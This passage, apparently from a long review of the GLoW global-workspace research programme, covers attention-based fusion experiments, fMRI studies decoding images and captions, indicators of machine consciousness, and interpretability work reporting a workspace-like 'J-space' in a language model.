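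This query comes only from the inputs, unlike the roadmap's. The task influences $Q$ and $K$ during training, but at run time the mechanism receives no instruction about what to attend to.

Bertin-Johannet and colleagues tested whether the attention mechanism could ignore damaged inputs. They trained the workspace and a set of classifiers on clean data, froze both, and trained only $Q$ and $K$ on corrupted data. On Simple Shapes, they added noise to two of three modalities (images, text and attributes). On MM-IMDb, a collection of films, they damaged either the poster or the plot summary.

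On Simple Shapes, this stage trained 4,544 parameters, compared with 92,578 for DynMM and 113,340 for GMU, two existing methods for combining modalities. The workspace system performed well at the noise levels it had trained on and beat both methods at most of the others. These counts include only the parameters each system trained on corrupted data, though. For MM-IMDb, the supplement lists 7.98 million total parameters for the workspace system, more than DynMM's 4.48 million or GMU's 5.01 million.

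The mechanism also worked in situations it hadn't been trained for. After learning to ignore noise while classifying one attribute, such as colour, it improved classification of the other four about as much. In another experiment, one modality was always noisy during training, so relying on it never helped. When that modality could be the only clean one at test time, accuracy fell by less than 5%. The two rival methods did much worse, even with classifiers retrained for the new conditions.

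Bertin-Johannet and colleagues then trained the attention mechanism without one modality and added that modality at test time. The workspace itself had already trained on all three. The mechanism gave the added modality more weight when it was clean and less when it was noisy. This is possible because all modalities share the same workspace format and the same $K$, so a sign of noise learned from one can apply to another. DynMM and GMU can't accept an extra input, so the only comparison was with random weights.

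The transfer is good evidence that a shared format is useful, but the film data are weaker evidence for the filtering. Even the heaviest damage lowered performance by only about 7%, and the correlation between how damaged an input was and the weight it received was −0.29, compared with −0.64 on Simple Shapes.

Finally, the researchers predicted films' genres from undamaged posters and plot summaries, this time training the attention mechanism together with the workspace. The scores below are macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that accounts for both missed genres and false alarms and weights all 23 genres equally. CoMM is another method for learning joint representations. Its simpler version trains only a linear classifier on the finished representation, while the fine-tuned version adjusts the whole model to the task. The columns show which pretrained vision-language model supplied the modules.

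| System | CLIP modules | BLIP-2 modules |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace, random weights | 50.00 | 60.41 |
| Workspace, learned attention | 53.48 | 65.34 |
| CoMM, linear classifier | 54.63 | 58.44 |
| CoMM, fine-tuned | 58.97 | 62.00 |

The workspace's score of 65.34 is the highest in the table, but unlike CoMM, the workspace was trained with the genre labels as a third modality. The labels weren't available as inputs at test time. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues warn against reading the scores as a strict ranking, and with CLIP modules the workspace scores below CoMM. The gain of 3.5 to 5 points over random weights is more reliable, because both versions of the workspace were trained with the labels.

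All these tests use single, static examples, and the mechanism selects inputs once. The researchers propose running it repeatedly over time, which the roadmap's chains of operations would require.

### The question of scale

In his 2024 slides, VanRullen gave two possible answers to the limits of multimodal AI: "bigger models, trained with even more data" or a "change of paradigm". Large general models have since improved a lot through the first approach, and by late 2026 they handle images, text and arithmetic in a single system. In these experiments, the GLoW researchers mostly compare their models with small networks that they trained themselves.

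Small networks are good for testing what a component does. For example, replacing learned attention with random weights isolates the effect of attention and takes little compute. But such comparisons can't show that the component would still help a model with far more data and parameters, which may learn the same ability without it.

The Transformer that failed at addition had seen only single-digit sums and had no general training. Large language models add much longer numbers, so its failure doesn't show that Transformers can't add. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen cite earlier work in which language models calculated more accurately when they wrote down intermediate steps, and they compare the workspace to an internal scratchpad. A large model can therefore get some of the benefit of chaining from text alone. The experiment leaves open whether a workspace would do this more reliably or with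 less training.

Connecting a workspace to large pretrained modules is one way to close the gap, and the film experiment is a modest start. Learned attention still helped when the data were real posters and text. But CLIP and BLIP-2 had already learned from huge numbers of image–text pairs, so the experiment can't support the project's original argument that a workspace reduces the need for such pairs.

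The gap is wider for agents. GW-Dreamer's tenfold saving comes from a task with six possible actions and a single shape on a black background, while researchers now evaluate general multimodal models as robot controllers. *RobotWorld* (2026) is a benchmark for this across diverse tasks and types of robot.

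## Brain scans and the question of machine consciousness, 2023–2026

As part of GLoW's neuroscience work, Mitja Nikolaus led two brain-scanning studies, published in April and November 2026, to look for regions that respond to the meaning of something whether a person sees it or reads about it. Such regions should exist if vision and language share a workspace.

### Decoding images and captions

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany activity in nearby neurons. The Toulouse scanner took readings every two seconds from blocks of brain tissue about 3 millimetres wide. Decoding means working out from these readings what the person was looking at.

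Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, used a simple kind of decoder. A pretrained network first turns each stimulus $i$ into a feature vector $y_i$. The decoder then learns a matrix $W$ that predicts this vector from the brain activity $x_i$, using ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert y_i - W x_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

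To score a prediction, the researchers compared it with the features of the correct stimulus and those of every other candidate. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the correct stimulus is closer, so guessing gives 50%.

A modality-specific decoder trains on brain responses to images alone or captions alone. A modality-agnostic decoder trains on both and gets no information about which kind of stimulus the person saw.

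Training the second kind requires recordings of people seeing pictures and reading text separately. Films are unsuitable because images and speech arrive together and often have different content. The team therefore recorded a new dataset, SemReps-8K, and released it publicly. Over ten or eleven sessions, six people each saw more than 8,000 photographs and captions from COCO, shown one at a time for 2.5 seconds. They pressed a button whenever a stimulus matched the one before it, including when a caption correctly described the preceding photograph. The test set was 70 photographs and their 70 captions, and each person saw every item about 26 times to reduce noise.

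Each participant also memorised three captions before the first scan. During the sessions, a number on the screen indicated which of the three scenes to imagine for ten seconds.

The table gives pairwise accuracy, averaged over participants and over the networks that supplied the features.

| Decoder trained on | Images and captions | Imagined scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 78.15% | 69.42% |
| Captions | 72.52% | 70.02% |
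| Both | 81.86% | 72.47% |

The first column of scores favours the joint decoder, because half of each modality-specific decoder's test is in a modality it never trained on. On images alone, the joint decoder was about as accurate as the image decoder. On captions alone, it beat the caption decoder by about 3.6 percentage points. Nikolaus and colleagues attribute this to its larger training set, which also included brain responses to images. Those extra data could help with captions only if the brain responds to images and captions in partly similar ways.

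The specific decoders also worked across modalities, though less well. Those trained on captions scored 73.31% on images, and those trained on images scored 68.03% on captions. The imagery result is weaker evidence because the advantage is only about 3 points and each person imagined just three scenes.

### Where the shared patterns are

The researchers next ran a searchlight analysis, which trains separate decoders on each small patch of the brain's surface, about 9 millimetres in radius. A patch counted as modality-invariant only if the joint decoder beat chance on both images and captions, the image decoder beat chance on captions, and the caption decoder beat chance on images.

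Patches that passed were widespread, especially in the left hemisphere. The strongest were where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and others were further down the temporal lobe, in the precuneus on the brain's inner surface, and in frontal regions. The researchers could also decode imagined scenes from many of the same places. The rival hub-and-spoke theory treats the front of the temporal lobes as the brain's centre for meaning. That area was not among the strongest, but this is only weak evidence against the theory because fMRI picks up a poor signal there.

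The journal eLife published the reviewers' objections with the paper. One reviewer argued that successful decoding across modalities doesn't show that the brain holds an abstract meaning, because people may picture a scene while reading its caption, or silently name what they see in a photograph. The matching task encouraged this by making them compare captions with photographs. Nikolaus and colleagues agreed that their analysis can't separate abstract representations from ones that merely overlap. They had called both the decoders and the brain patterns "modality-agnostic". They renamed the patterns "modality-invariant", meaning only that the patterns share a significant amount of structure.

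Another reviewer worried that showing stimuli so close together might have biased the decoders, since decoding succeeded in some regions that don't usually respond to pictures. The team checked this by shifting one participant's brain data by a whole run, so that it no longer lined up with the stimuli. Accuracy fell to 47% for images, 43% for captions and 50% for imagery, roughly what guessing would give. The result is reassuring, but the check covered only one participant and the whole-brain decoder, not the searchlight.

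After revision, one reviewer still doubted that training a decoder on both modalities makes it rely on shared information, because it could learn separate cues for each. The improvement on captions suggests that the decoder uses at least some shared information. The other reviewer still found the logic of combining four tests unclear. The later attention study used only the two cross-modality tests and found nearly the same regions, so the map doesn't depend much on that choice.

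Under GWT, the regions could be either part of the workspace or specialised modules that receive its broadcast. CORDIS therefore calls them "a pool of candidates" for the workspace. Nikolaus and colleagues also found their map compatible with all the main theories of shared meaning they considered, so it doesn't favour GWT over the others.

### What happens without attention

In GWT, information needs attention to enter the workspace. In *Attention increases the spread of modality-invariant information across the cortex*, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026) rescanned five of the earlier participants to see what attention changes. The participants saw the 140 test stimuli in a mixed sequence, but in each run they attended only to the images or only to the captions, pressing a button when two successive stimuli of that kind matched. The researchers reused the decoders from the first experiment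 without retraining them.

Stimuli were harder to decode when participants ignored them. When decoders were tested on the same modality they were trained on, accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points for captions and 5 for images, perhaps because it is easier to avoid reading a caption than to avoid seeing a photograph. Accuracy also fell when decoders were trained on one modality and tested on the other, but it stayed above chance.

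In the searchlight analysis, modality-invariant information about ignored stimuli appeared mainly in one small area around the junction of the left temporal and parietal lobes. When people attended to the stimuli, it spread across temporal, parietal and frontal regions.

GWT would predict this spread if attention controls access to a broadcast. But people may also imagine the scene when they attend to a caption, or name a photograph's contents when they attend to the photograph. Either could spread shared information without a workspace.

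The small area is harder to reconcile with the view that the brain extracts modality-invariant information only from what it attends to. Nikolaus and colleagues, who trace this view to Baars, suggest that participants sometimes noticed stimuli they were supposed to ignore, or that the brain processes the meaning of individual words without attention. The second explanation is compatible with later versions of GWT. Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache, who developed the theory together, published brain-imaging evidence in 1998 that people process meaning unconsciously.

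The team had hoped that varying attention would separate the workspace from the modules that receive its broadcasts, but it is hard to see how it could. If an ignored stimulus never enters the workspace, there is nothing to broadcast, so the workspace and the receiving modules should both lose the information. The experiment also varied attention rather than awareness, and people may well have been conscious of photographs they were ignoring. A closer test of GWT would compare trials in which people did and didn't notice the same faint stimulus, using a method fast enough to detect ignition, which begins about a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears.

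### The missing comparison with a GLW

Neither study compares brain activity with a GLW. The first used features from many existing networks, including ResNet, GPT-2, CLIP and ImageBind, a Meta model that places several modalities in one shared space. The second mainly used ImageBind. The CORDIS summary lists no other brain comparison from the first two years, so the work published so far has identified places in the brain to look for a workspace but has not tested whether VanRullen's model resembles the brain activity there.

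The researchers could run such a test on SemReps-8K by using a GLW's workspace vectors as the decoder's target. A high score alone would not mean much, because with joint decoders GPT-2, a language model never trained on images, scored 85.31%, close to ImageBind's 85.71%. It would be more useful to compare the GLW with a similar model that has the same modules and training data but no broadcast. If the GLW predicted activity in the modality-invariant regions better, the result would support the proposed match with the brain.

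### Indicators of consciousness

GWT is a theory of consciousness, so building a machine on its principles raises the question of whether the machine could be conscious. VanRullen and Kanai co-wrote two papers on how to assess this, both led by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long. The first was a 2023 report, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, and the second appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026.

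Their method uses scientific theories of consciousness to list properties, called indicators, that each theory implies a conscious system should have. Researchers then examine how an AI system works to see which indicators it has. The method assumes computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of.

Four of the indicators come from GWT. Butlin, Long and two co-authors restate them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of invited responses to a study by the AI company Anthropic. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of GLoW's published designs, not an assessment by Butlin's or VanRullen's group.

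| Indicator | What it requires | GLoW's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | Several specialised subsystems that do sophisticated work in parallel | Partly met: only two or three modules, some of them very simple |
| Bottleneck | A workspace with limited capacity, and attention that selects what enters | Partly met: the workspaces are small, but the first model and GW-Dreamer have no learned selection |
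| Global broadcast | The workspace sends its content to every module | Largely met in form: decoders carry the content back, but most modules do little with it |
| Selection | What enters depends on the workspace's current state, so the workspace can direct modules through a complex task | Partly met, by two separate systems |

The addition system selects in sequence, but its selections don't depend on the workspace's contents. Selection in the artificial attention mechanism does depend on them, but happens only once. Combining the two would bring GLoW much closer to the full set. However, none of the experiments, including those with GW-Dreamer, tested for consciousness.

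Even a system with all four indicators might have no experiences. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to be in a mental state. A workspace provides access consciousness by definition, but may not provide phenomenal consciousness. In their commentary, Butlin and colleagues point out that scientists developed GWT to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious processing in people. The theory could therefore leave out something that all human brains have and machines lack, such as living cells or a body to regulate.

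Dehaene and Naccache reply that there is nothing further to explain. In their view, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace, and people feel that an ingredient is missing because they treat consciousness as a kind of magical essence. But here they assume the functionalism that critics reject. They also think that a conscious machine needs more than a workspace. It must monitor itself, for instance by detecting its own errors and the gaps in its knowledge. GLoW's published systems have no component trained to do this.

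How much the indicators count therefore depends on philosophical assumptions. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that current language models can be conscious at anywhere from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions and on how one reads the evidence. They present these figures as illustrations of how much the assumptions matter, not as a measured range.

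### A workspace that nobody designed

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic study by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), raises a different problem for GLoW because it reports a workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that was not built with one. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which internal activity makes the model more likely to produce it, now or later, on average across many texts. They call the resulting set of representations the J-space. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave the country's old currency as the franc, but it kept writing in Spanish. Suppressing the J-space left fluent writing largely intact but damaged multi-step reasoning. This resembles the division in GWT between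 a small, flexible workspace and a much larger amount of automatic processing. Huang and Wang extended the method to vision-language models and found that changing an internal concept could also redirect answers about images.

Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to a global workspace. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his commentary, he accepts that the J-space gives access to a kind of working memory but takes no firm position on the comparison with GWT. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for a privileged set of representations, but weaker evidence that they form a single workspace. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found separate modules or the brain's recurrent broadcast, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

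Verification is difficult because cutting a channel between modules shows only that the system needs it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) offers a stricter test. Suppose one module stores who is holding a football and another stores where everyone is. Jeff has the ball and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers replace the first module's message with one from a different story, in which Bill has the ball and is in the kitchen. The second module answers "room" if it ignores the message, and "kitchen" if it passes on an answer worked out elsewhere. It answers "hospital" only if it takes Bill's name from the message and looks up his location in its own memory, which is the kind of cooperation GWT describes.

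The last kind of answer appeared in 97% of cases in the small language models He and Wu built around a workspace. But another workspace model barely used its broadcast. Two more differed only in their training data, yet one cooperated and the other passed on finished answers. Building a workspace into a network therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will use it as GWT describes. The same test would be worth running on GLoW's models, since good performance alone can't show whether they use their workspaces that way either.

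Together with the Anthropic findings, this weakens the premise that flexible AI needs a built-in workspace, because large-scale training can apparently produce much of the same function by itself. However, Sonnet 4.5 learned from vastly more data than any of VanRullen's models, so a designed workspace might still achieve similar flexibility with less data. A designed workspace is also easier to study, because its builders know where it is and can control which modules connect to it.
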